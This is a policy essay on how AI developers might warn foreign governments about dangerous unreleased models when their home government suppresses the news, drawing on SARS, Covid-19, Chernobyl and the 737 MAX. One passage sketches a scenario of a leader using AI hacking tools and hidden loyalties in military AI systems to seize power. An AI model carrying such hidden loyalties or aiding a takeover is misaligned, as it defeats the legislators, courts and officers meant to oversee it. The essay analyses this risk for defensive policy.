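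The investigation into the summer's attacks may help settle whether the Commission's powers cover unreleased models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report that says an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. If the Commission fined OpenAI over that model and EU judges upheld the fine, companies would have to assume that the powers covered their own unreleased models. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts doubtful about how far those powers extend.

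If the government takes the model for its own use, foreign regulators have almost no legal power to respond. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the text). A company might lose this exemption if its staff also used the model for ordinary work. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that it is hard in practice to separate national security from public security, which the Act treats differently. But even if a European court accepted these arguments, EU inspectors would not get access to another country's intelligence agency, and states generally cannot fine one another for what their spies do.

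### Defences and public warnings

A government does not need permission to protect its own hospitals, banks and power companies, and it can tell them to prepare for attacks without naming the developer or accusing anyone.

Governments have already given a general warning of this kind. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies said in a joint statement that advanced AI would fundamentally change offensive hacking within months. They told leaders to "act now" and urged companies to use AI in their own defences (Berger 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*). The *Financial Times* complained that the statement left unclear what the governments themselves were doing to make their countries safer.

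Washington's order barring foreigners from Anthropic's models was still in force when the American agency signed the joint statement, so a dispute over access to models need not stop governments from warning the public together. But the home government agreed to this statement. A captured government would not sign a statement about a tool it wanted to keep, and it could ask the other four to wait. They would then have to publish without it or stay quiet.

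### Whose secret it is

Whether officials may pass on a warning depends partly on who gave it to them. Intelligence services generally follow the third-party rule, under which a service may not publish a partner's secret or pass it to anyone else without the partner's consent. Partners share more because they trust one another to follow this rule.

The rule weakens relay notification. If the United States told Britain about the hacking model through intelligence channels, Britain could not tell Japan without American consent. Under parallel notification, the information comes from a company, so Britain would not need American consent to share it. Britain would still have to honor any confidentiality it had promised the company.

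British officials could lose this advantage by accident. They would naturally start by asking an American agency whether the warning was true. If the agency replied with classified comments, the British file would contain American intelligence, and cautious lawyers might treat the whole file as American property. An institute should therefore keep the company's notice in a separate file and send it to the people who must act on it before asking the home government anything.

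British ministers fought hard to keep an ally's secret in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident who had been held at Guantánamo Bay. Judges wanted to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about his mistreatment, but David Miliband, the foreign secretary, objected that the United States might share less intelligence in future. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication anyway, largely because an American court had already made findings about the treatment. The White House said it was deeply disappointed, but the intelligence partnership survived. In 2013 Parliament passed a law that made it much harder for judges to order such disclosures.

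The case suggests that breaking the rule once does less harm than ministers fear. But it took judges to break it, and a warning about an AI model would go to officials and ministers instead.

### What recipients stand to lose

Most of the governments likely to receive a warning depend on the United States for something hard to replace. Britain's nuclear missiles come from a stock it shares with the US Navy. American companies design most of the advanced chips that European and Asian laboratories use, and the US government decides where those companies may sell them. For about a week in March 2025, the US government stopped sharing intelligence that Ukraine badly needed for its war, to press Ukraine towards negotiations.

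The United States can also punish a country directly for its technology policy. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, and four campaigners from entering the United States. An official in Brussels deciding whether to publish a warning about an American model has reason to fear similar retaliation.

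Washington and American developers can also pressure foreign governments by controlling access to models. The Council of the EU acknowledged in July 2026 that advanced AI capabilities come mainly from outside the EU. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 at three months. An agency that has spent months obtaining a model won't want to lose it by embarrassing the people who supplied it.

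A government that receives a warning may also want the capability for itself. The National Cyber Security Centre, which would advise British hospitals, is part of GCHQ, the agency that breaks into foreign computers for the British government. GCHQ said in 2018 that it normally tells software makers about flaws it finds, but sometimes keeps one for its own use. Officials might weigh a warning about a hacking model the same way before telling anyone else.

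The European Commission is less exposed to this temptation because it has no spy agency that hacks. But it wants to build such models in Europe, and its July 2026 press release on AI and cybersecurity called for continued investment in "sovereign advanced AI capabilities" (European Commission, 2026). A warning would strengthen the case for that spending. The Commission could still warn hospitals, but a recipient that treats a warning mainly as news about a competitor will be slow to share it.

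### Allies who have acted

Still, allies sometimes resist Washington. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean. American forces were killing the people on such boats, and British officials reportedly believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called the report false. The British government declined to discuss intelligence matters.

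A month earlier, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services had told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans. They said they watched for the politicisation of their intelligence and its use in human rights abuses. They also described their working relationship with the American agencies as good.

These reports are somewhat encouraging, because they concern two of Washington's closest partners and the British one, if true, shows a government accepting some risk to a relationship it depends on. But both countries withheld their own secrets, which they could do without publishing anything. Britain's reported limit covered one kind of operation, and Britain never announced it. The motive also does not apply well to AI. A British official who supplied a boat's location might share legal responsibility for the deaths, but an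 official who ignored a warning about an AI model would probably face no such liability.

Danish intelligence officials went further in public, writing in their annual assessment of December 2025 that the United States was using economic threats against its allies and no longer ruled out using military force against them. Denmark had an unusual reason to say so, because President Trump wanted Greenland. In November 2025, Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, announced that his country would stop sharing intelligence with the United States because of the boat strikes, but within days members of his government said that cooperation would continue.

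Governments seem most willing to act when they can do so quietly or when the threat is to their own territory. A warning about a hacking tool meets both conditions, because a ministry can order security fixes without explaining why, and the tool could be used against the country's own hospitals.

### Hacking tools and power grabs

The warning might instead concern a capability that threatens mainly the developer's own country, such as AI systems that would let a president replace disobedient officials. There is a good argument that foreign governments would do little about it. Their voters would not feel the harm, they would have nothing to repair, and any protest would look like interference in another country's politics. Governments also often tolerate a power grab by a useful partner. After Egypt's army overthrew the elected president in 2013, the American government avoided deciding whether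 this was a coup, because deciding that it was would have obliged it to cut off aid. It suspended part of the aid and restored it in 2015.

A power grab in a very powerful country is arguably not an internal matter. Britain and Japan rely on American promises to defend them, and a president whom Congress and the courts could no longer restrain could break those promises at will. A leader who had used AI to defeat opponents at home could also use it against other countries. Foreign governments have sometimes intervened over smaller threats. When Yahya Jammeh, president of the Gambia, refused to leave office after losing an election, neighbouring states sent troops in January 2017 and he went into exile. But the Gambia is tiny and almost surrounded by Senegal, and nobody could force out a leader of the United States or China that way.

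Foreign governments seem to have stronger reasons not to act in the short run, when a warning matters most. Their officials would understand the danger of a power grab, but they could not be sure one was coming, and they would have to keep dealing with the leader if it succeeded. They would probably ask a few discreet questions and make their own plans.

In Forethought's scenario, the president needs hacking tools to disable the army's robots. Software repairs that British officials had sought to protect their own hospitals would also protect those robots, provided the army used the same software and installed the updates.

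Such repairs would not reveal a hidden loyalty to the president in the army's own AI systems. A warning about that would have to get back to the legislators, judges and officers who could still refuse to use the systems. A foreign government could send them the warning, but doing so would mean taking sides against the leader of a powerful ally, which is much riskier than quietly withholding intelligence about boats.

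## Earlier cases of warnings that crossed borders

Governments have hidden dangers before, and other countries have sometimes found out. Disease outbreaks provide the fullest record, because governments rewrote the international rules after one cover-up and then had to rely on the new rules in a pandemic. A nuclear accident and two plane crashes are shorter examples. In each case the home government was silent or slow, and a foreign or international channel provided information.

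### SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new form of pneumonia, probably infected its first patient in the southern Chinese city of Foshan in mid-November 2002. On 27 November, a media-scanning system that the World Health Organization (WHO) ran with Canada picked up signs of an influenza outbreak in southern China (Ge 2025, *Empowered by Information*). The WHO asked the Chinese government for details, but the government dismissed the request. Under the rules of the time, the WHO could not tell other countries about an outbreak until the affected country confirmed it.

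Chinese officials knew much more by January. A chapter by Yanzhong Huang in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) describes a "top secret" report that health experts sent to the authorities in Guangdong, the affected province, on 27 January. Nobody with the authority to open it was available for three days. Chinese law made any infectious disease a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who spoke about SARS risked prosecution. Guangdong officials could not discuss the report with other provinces. Neighbouring Hong Kong heard nothing and soon had its own epidemic.

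On 10 February, after Hong Kong's media reported an epidemic, the WHO asked again. This time the Chinese government confirmed the outbreak but said it was under control, and the next day Guangdong announced 305 cases. The WHO kept monitoring but issued no warning. On 23 February the province's propaganda officials stopped the press from covering the disease.

The WHO changed course because of reports from other places. Hospital staff were falling ill in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi, and on 28 February Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Vietnam, reported a suspected new contagious disease. The WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, 105 days after the first clue.

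The concealment continued even then. WHO experts arrived in China in late March, but the government kept them out of Guangdong until 2 April. That day the WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, the first such advice in its history. The health minister responded by telling reporters that SARS was under control. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in Beijing, emailed two television stations to accuse the minister of lying. Neither followed up, but *Time* magazine published the story on its website on 9 April. Jiang had counted 106 cases in Beijing, while the ministry admitted to 19, according to PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003). On 17 April the Communist Party's top leaders ordered officials to stop hiding cases, and three days later the health minister and Beijing's mayor lost their jobs.

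Chinese officials also misled their own leaders about SARS. Beijing's city government hid the scale of its epidemic from the party leadership until April, and on 2 April the cabinet declared SARS under control after a misleading briefing from the health ministry. A warning sent abroad can therefore help honest people in the home government. In the invented case, the news might come back from London to ministers or legislators from whom the official had hidden it.

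Openness in January would have given hospitals in Beijing and Hong Kong some warning before their first SARS patients arrived, but it would not have stopped the disease by itself. The secret report didn't mention signs that SARS was highly contagious, and Canada, which was not hiding anything, also struggled to control it.

### The rules that followed

In 2005 the WHO's members rewrote the *International Health Regulations*, a binding agreement that now covers 196 countries. Under the new version, which took effect in June 2007, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event in its territory may be an international emergency. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.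 SARS and three other diseases qualify automatically.

The larger change was that the WHO could now use reports from sources other than the affected government, such as doctors, newspapers or other countries, though it must ask that government to verify them before acting. The government must give at least an initial reply, and whatever information is available, within 24 hours. The WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the government refuses, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk". Other governments must also, as far as practicable, report within 24 hours any evidence of a danger abroad that reaches them through infected travellers or contaminated goods.

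A captured government could still delay notification by prolonging its assessment, because the 24-hour deadline runs from the end of the assessment. The Regulations allow two days for the assessment, but outsiders can't easily tell when it began. A rule for AI developers should count the deadline from when the test produces its result.

The Regulations also generally bar the WHO from sharing a government's official reports with other countries until the WHO has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or found that the disease is likely to escape control or needs immediate international measures. This restriction does not cover information from newspapers. A similar rule for AI would let a home government delay the news to everyone else by notifying an international body early.

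People who report unofficially have less protection than governments do. The WHO must share their reports with member states and may keep a source confidential only "where it is duly justified". An engineer who told an international AI body about the invented company's model would want the body to keep their identity confidential by default.

### The first weeks of Covid-19

The new rules worked much faster when the next dangerous coronavirus appeared. At the request of the WHO's members, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed the response to Covid-19, and its *COVID-19* (2021) reconstructs the first weeks almost day by day.

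On 30 December 2019, the health commission in the Chinese city of Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business news site reported one of them the next morning, and by the end of that day the WHO had learned of the cases in three ways. Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to the WHO to ask about the news reports. ProMED, a website that collects reports of outbreaks, posted a machine translation, which a media-scanning system flagged to WHO headquarters. The WHO's office in China also read a public bulletin describing 27 cases, which the Wuhan commission issued that afternoon.

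The WHO requested information on 1 January and formal verification on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed it that day on 44 cases. On 5 January, six days after the notices to hospitals, the WHO alerted every government.

But governments learned little more from the alert than that a cluster of pneumonia existed. Foreign laboratories needed a genetic sequence of the virus to develop tests. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome by 2 January, but no sequence was published until 11 January. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had finished that one on 5 January, and Zhang allowed Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, to put it online. The Chinese authorities reportedly closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after it was published. Chinese experts did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, three days before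 Wuhan went into lockdown.

*How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the companion volume to the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, found that information about the COVID-19 cases "was not available quickly enough" and that some of the reporting requirements were too vague. The main report also blamed the International Health Regulations, calling them "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action. Computers were collecting news of outbreaks within hours, while the official process had step-by-step confidentiality and verification requirements. The panel thought the WHO could have told countries to assume the virus spread between people until the evidence showed otherwise.

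The WHO's power to share information after a refusal was of little use, because China never clearly refused to cooperate. China held briefings, and on 15 January it agreed to a visit to Wuhan, which took place five days later. The official in the invented case could also avoid a clear refusal. If an international body asked about the hacking model, the AI ministry could reply within a day that tests were continuing, offer a meeting the following week and supply a partial account.

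Other governments then wasted much of the time the early alert had given them. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when it knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. Most governments took no forceful action until March, and the panel called February "a lost month". It concluded that they had not grasped how serious the threat was and had seen waiting as cheaper than acting. Governments could easily respond the same way to a one-page warning about an AI model. They should therefore decide in advance how they will respond, including which agencies to tell and which security updates to order.

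### The 2024 amendments and the American departure

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Expert independent panel calls for urgent reform of pandemic prevention and response* asked governments to let the WHO publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately, without anyone's approval. The WHO's members agreed to much less in the amendments they adopted in June 2024. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that when a government refuses to cooperate, the WHO "should" now share information with other countries, where the old text used "may". The danger must still be large enough to justify sharing, and the WHO must still take the government's views into account. The amendments also created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency".

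The amended International Health Regulations came into force on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), but not for the United States. In July 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio rejected them as a threat to American sovereignty. The United States left the WHO altogether in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. It is unclear whether the older Regulations still bind the country.

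A government that dislikes an international channel can therefore leave it, at least if it is powerful enough to withstand the consequences. An AI treaty under which governments pass on the warnings would have the same weakness, and the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, has just shown that it is willing to leave such a channel. A duty that the EU places directly on developers would survive an American withdrawal from a treaty, although developers might still fear punishment at home for complying.

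State and city governments can work with international bodies even when their national government does not. California, Illinois, New York state and New York City have joined the WHO's network for detecting and responding to outbreaks, Health Policy Watch reports. California and New York require safety reports from AI developers, or soon will. They could make similar arrangements with foreign AI institutes if state law allowed them to share those reports.

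### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government evacuated the neighbouring town on the afternoon of 27 April but announced nothing to the rest of its people or to other countries. On the morning of 28 April a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish engineers found no leak in their own reactor. Readings from elsewhere and the direction of the wind suggested that the radiation came from the Soviet Union, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. At about nine that evening the state news agency acknowledged it in a statement of a few sentences.

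The Soviet government had kept silent about the Chernobyl accident for just under three days. Radiation readings taken abroad forced it to admit that an accident had happened, but it still did not explain the danger. Kyiv held its May Day parade as planned, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not address the public about the accident until 14 May.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed in September 1986 and took effect a month later. A country must notify others "forthwith" of any nuclear accident whose fallout could matter to them, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. This is close to parallel notification, except that the home government sends the warning. The Convention sets no deadline in hours and gives the IAEA no power to inspect a country that stays silent. Reporting accidents with nuclear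 weapons is voluntary.

In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, in the air. The evidence pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia's state nuclear company denied any accident there, and no country ever notified the others that it was the source. Instruments in dozens of countries had recorded the release, but the Convention could not make a government admit to it.

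### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice within five months. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The day after the second crash, China told its airlines to stop flying the plane. Britain, the EU and several other authorities grounded it or closed their airspace to it on 12 March. That evening the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, said that its review had found no "systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. Canada closed its airspace to the plane the next day, citing satellite data that suggested similar flight paths in the two crashes. Within hours the FAA grounded the plane too, citing satellite data and new evidence from the crash site.

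Foreign regulators usually relied on the FAA to judge American planes, so it was remarkable that they grounded the MAX first, though only by two days. Some of them acted on much less evidence than the FAA wanted, and waiting for data does not necessarily mean that a regulator is captured. But after the first crash, FAA staff had estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the estimate became public only in December 2019, when a congressional committee released it. If foreign regulators had received the estimate in 2018, they might have grounded the plane before the second crash.

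Foreign regulators were able to ground the aircraft because airlines were flying it in their airspace, but no foreign regulator has comparable power over an unreleased AI model.

### Why governments hide outbreaks

A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists, exports and flights within days. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) describes the problem as governments' inability to make believable promises. Every country would be safer if all reported quickly and none overreacted, but a government that reports cannot be sure the others won't close their borders, so it has a reason to keep quiet.

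Several studies suggest that governments respond to this fear. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required all pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly focused on those from countries where the disease was common. A country that reported meningitis could therefore expect more trouble for its pilgrims. The incentive reversed in 1996, when the WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show an epidemic.

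Relative to the earlier trend, an additional 5% of the countries stopped reporting cases each year after the Saudi rule. Once countries could get vaccine by reporting, an additional 6.2% started reporting each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no significant change. When Laxminarayan and his colleagues used measles as a comparison, the estimated fall in reporting after the Saudi rule was smaller and the evidence for it weaker, but the rise after 1996 remained. They note that the vaccine scheme also brought better reporting methods, which may explain part of the rise, and that their study cannot prove cause and effect.

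Meningitis reporting fell only a little in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a long history of epidemics, but fell steeply outside it. A country in the belt could not credibly claim that it suddenly had no meningitis, while its neighbours outside the belt could deny an outbreak with little risk of contradiction.

The same pattern appears across a wider range of diseases. *Concealing Disease*, a study of how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found that both unwillingness to report and poor surveillance caused delays. A survey of field epidemiologists in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* found fear below the level of national governments too. Of 56 respondents, 43% said that fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on whether people reported outbreaks, and 39% said the same of pressure not to report. The survey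 was small and recorded opinions, but its respondents do the reporting themselves.

Ge tested whether the WHO's new power to publish without consent made governments more open. Ge counted the outbreak notices that the WHO published about 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, and used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure each country's political distance from the United States. Ge theorizes that politically distant countries gain most from hiding an outbreak because they expect closed borders and little help if they report it. Once the WHO can announce the outbreak anyway, hiding it no longer keeps the borders open.

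After the reform, the number of notices about these countries rose relative to the others. Distance from China or Russia made no such difference. The size of the rise is uncertain, since the estimate more than quadrupled when Ge added controls, including one for each country's own trend. The notices may partly reflect the WHO's choices about what to publish, although the result held when Ge removed notices that showed no sign of government cooperation.

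This is the best evidence that an outside channel can make a home government more honest, rather than just informing others when it is not. But Ge's model assumes that the WHO can detect the outbreak itself, and if it can't, its right to publish is no threat to a government that hides one.

### What outsiders could not see

| Case | What outsiders noticed | First international alert or foreign action | What stayed hidden |
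|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | News reports; sick hospital staff abroad | WHO alert, 105 days after its first clue | Patients in Beijing's military hospitals |
| Covid-19 | A news report and a public bulletin | WHO alert, 6 days after the notices to hospitals | Spread between people |
| Chernobyl | Radiation in Sweden | Swedish inquiries, 2 days after the explosion | A known flaw in the control rods |
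| 737 MAX | Two crashes | Chinese grounding, 1 day after the second crash | Boeing's own simulator result |
| Invented AI case | Nothing | None | The hacking ability |

Fallout, infections and crashes all leave evidence in other countries, but a laboratory test result does not. The invented company's model could sit on its servers for a year without anyone abroad detecting it.

The Chernobyl and Boeing cases each include a much closer match for the AI problem: a dangerous test result held by the testers' own organisation. In 1983, engineers starting up another Soviet plant of the same type found that inserting the control rods, which was supposed to cut the reactor's power, could briefly raise it. The designers told other plants but had not fixed the rods by 1986, when the flaw contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds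 to respond when the MAX's new flight-control software unexpectedly pushed the nose down, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and the same software later helped cause both MAX crashes.

Outside observation gave fast warnings of the accidents, but no foreign government learned of the earlier test results in time to use them. Swedish instruments detected radiation only after the Chernobyl reactor had exploded, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after 346 people had died.

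Hidden AI capabilities can sometimes be discovered. Another company may reach the same ability a few months later and announce it, or a foreign institute may find it in a released model. Either could reveal that the first company had stayed silent, if that company had to keep dated test records and eventually hand them over. Fear of later discovery might discourage a company from hiding a result, but it would not protect the hospitals in the meantime, and it would have little effect on a government that planned never to release the model.

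The developer's report is therefore a weaker basis for a warning than the signals in the earlier cases. When China said that SARS was under control, doctors in Hanoi were treating patients whose illness suggested otherwise. If the invented company reported no dangerous capabilities, foreign governments would have no similar evidence to check its claim against. Every developer is like a country outside the belt in the meningitis study, because it can deny a finding with little risk of contradiction.

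By the logic that Ge describes, parallel notification could still give a home government a reason to be honest if officials knew that a warning would go abroad whatever they did. The company would have to commit to sending the warning before it ran the test, because if it decided afterwards, officials would still have a reason to keep the result secret.

Governments that receive warnings can ease a company's fears about sending them. A developer that warns several governments risks bans, investigations and lost customers, much as a country that reports an outbreak risks closed borders. Governments struggle to promise one another restraint, but a regulator can write a promise to companies into law. The EU, for instance, could bar fines based on a prompt warning about an unreleased model. It could also offer something in return, as the vaccine scheme did, such as free testing by its experts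 or help securing the model against theft. The protection should not cover harm the model causes, or a company could escape liability for a dangerous release by sending a notice first.

None of this helps if the company wants to hide the result. The remedy would be either an evaluator with its own duty to report or a foreign inspector with a right to see the test records, whom the home government would have to let in. China let American inspectors see its companies' audit papers only when refusing threatened those companies' listings on American stock exchanges. Foreign regulators could similarly make inspection a condition of selling AI models in their markets. To see a developer's unreleased models, they would have to make sales of its released models conditional on inspecting the unreleased ones too.

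## How much each extra recipient adds

An honest developer with a captured home government still has to decide how many foreign governments to warn. Each one is another chance that somebody will act, but also another place the warning can leak from. A small probability model gives a sense of how quickly the benefit shrinks as the list grows. It counts a warning as suppressed if no foreign government acts on it, and it uses four quantities:

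- *b* is the chance that the home government stops the warning before it leaves the country.
- *c* is the chance that all the foreign recipients fail for one shared reason, such as fear of the same ally.
- *r* is the chance that any one recipient fails for reasons of its own, such as a minister who doubts the test.
- *n* is the number of foreign recipients.

The chance of suppression, *P*, is then:

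*P* = *b* + (1 − *b*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*ⁿ]

Suppose *b* is 0.1, *c* is 0.2, *r* is 0.5 and there are three recipients. Of 1,000 warnings, 100 never leave the country. Of the 900 that do, 180 fail because the shared reason stops every recipient. Each recipient fails on its own half the time, so all three fail for one in eight of the remaining 720 warnings, or 90. In total, 370 of the 1,000 warnings fail, so *P* is 0.37.

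These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and the results are useful only for comparing one choice with another.

| Chance of being stopped at home (*b*) | 1 recipient | 3 recipients | 5 recipients | Lower limit, however many recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The first few recipients help substantially, but after that, making the warning more likely to leave the country helps much more than adding recipients. With *b* at 0.5, going from three recipients to five lowers the chance of suppression by about four percentage points, while keeping three recipients and cutting *b* to 0.1 lowers it by 28. Adding recipients can never bring *P* below *b* + (1 − *b*)*c*, because extra recipients don't help if the warning never leaves the country or if a shared reason stops them all.

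Washington easily restricted access to models in 2026, which suggests that *b* could be high when a company sends a warning at its own discretion. The most obvious way to lower *b* is a standing duty to notify, agreed before the test. A captured government that could no longer stop warnings at home would probably press the recipients harder, which would raise *c*. Even if *c* doubled to 0.4, three recipients with *b* at 0.1 would give a *P* of 0.53, still better than the 0.65 in the table.

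### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers have long known that backups can fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. The plane could fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The plane had flown into volcanic ash, which clogged all four. The engines restarted once it dropped out of the cloud. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too big to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which made the same error milliseconds later.

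Foreign institutes could all fail for the same reason, as the Ariane computers did. Their network's published guidance should help them recognise a good test, which lowers *r*. But if they all judge warnings by that guidance and it has a blind spot, they will all dismiss the same warning.

Engineers often measure this problem with the beta factor, the share of one component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. In the example above, a single recipient fails 60% of the time and a third of those failures have a shared cause, so beta is about 33%. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, reproduces a 1987 checklist for estimating beta. The checklist assigns 30% to a system that scores worst on every point, from physical separation to training. Setting *c* at 0.2 is pessimistic by that standard, but it seems reasonable for governments that get their intelligence,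 chips and AI models from the same country.

Like the beta-factor model, the formula for *P* makes the simplifying assumption that a shared cause disables every component. In practice, American pressure might silence the British and Japanese governments but not the EU, and the true limit would then be lower than the one in the table.

Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause at once. If a warning to several governments fails, the root cause might be pressure from the home government, and the coupling factor might be the recipients' dependence on that government. A developer can do little about the pressure, but it can choose recipients that depend less on the home government.

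### Buying the silence of several watchdogs

Economists have studied a similar problem in the regulation of companies. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) examines whether dividing oversight among several self-interested regulators protects against capture. In this kind of model, a regulator who discovers a company's private information can report it to the government or hide it in return for a share of the company's gains. Laffont and Martimort found that dividing the monitoring can make such deals harder, because when one regulator reports honestly, it becomes more difficult, or impossible, for the other to make a secret deal with the company. The result depends on the regulators offering deals that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances.

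The model needs adjusting before it fits AI warnings. In the model, an honest government above the regulators sets their rewards and responds to their reports. With AI warnings, the home government is the party that wants silence, the foreign governments act as the regulators, and there is no such authority above Britain, Japan and the EU.

The other difficulty is that the regulators might cooperate. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, call this the major weakness of arguments for having several regulators. Regulators who collude perfectly are no better than one regulator. Members of a close intelligence alliance are not colluding in any corrupt sense, but if they decide their response together, notifying all of them may be no better than notifying one.

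Aubert and Laffont suggest that a government can make collusion harder by giving regulators different information. A developer could similarly send every recipient the same one-page notice but a different extract of the test records behind it. No recipient would then know exactly what the others could prove, so agreeing to suppress the warning would be riskier.

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a case closer to the hypothetical one, in which a government pays news outlets to hide a damaging story. The story is worth most to an outlet that runs it alone. To silence them all, the government therefore has to pay each outlet as if it would be the only one to publish, so the total cost grows with the number of outlets. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to the government, the story is worth 10 to a sole publisher, and it costs the government 2 to deliver 1 in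 favours. Each outlet then costs 20 to silence, so the government would pay to silence five outlets but not six.

A captured government likewise needs every recipient to stay silent, because a public warning from any one of them would make the others' silence useless. If it has to offer each of them something, such as a trade concession, every added recipient increases what it must give up. Besley and Prat also expect news outlets to be more independent under foreign owners, who are less beholden to the government, and the same reasoning favours foreign recipients over domestic ones.

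But threatening many governments is easier than bribing them, because a superpower has to pay for every bribe that succeeds but loses something by making a threat only if a government defies it. It could tell every recipient at once that it would cut off access to its models for any government that published the warning. The number of recipients would then matter much less, and the main danger would be the shared failure that *c* represents.

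### When extra guards make things worse

In the formula, recipients do not affect one another except through the shared reason. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argued that people and organisations often do affect one another. Sagan wrote after the September 2001 attacks, when experts were urging the United States to post more guards at its nuclear sites, and warned that more guards could mean less security.

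One of his reasons is that each addition brings a small chance of disabling everything. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his example of jet engines. An extra engine helps keep a plane in the air, but it could also catch fire and destroy the others. Boeing used this sort of calculation to conclude that two engines were safer than three or more on its 777. For AI warnings, the nearest equivalent is a false all-clear. If a respected institute announced, by mistake or because it had itself been captured, that a warning was exaggerated, smaller countries would probably stop worrying.

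Another of Sagan's reasons is shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. Similarly, an official in Singapore might see London and Brussels on the list of recipients and assume that officials there were dealing with the warning.

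How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed this by changing one of Sagan's assumptions. Sagan assumed that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so if the first guard is 75% effective, a force of six is useless. Bunn instead had each extra guard reduce effectiveness by 15% of its current level, and the force never collapsed. He thought this more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards.

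The table gives *P* from the formula under the same assumptions, with *b* at 0.1, *c* at 0.2 and a lone recipient that is 50% effective. In the last column, each recipient after the first adds a 5% chance of a false all-clear that stops everyone from acting.

| Foreign recipients | No effect on one another | Shirking, Bunn's version | Shirking, Sagan's version | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
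| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
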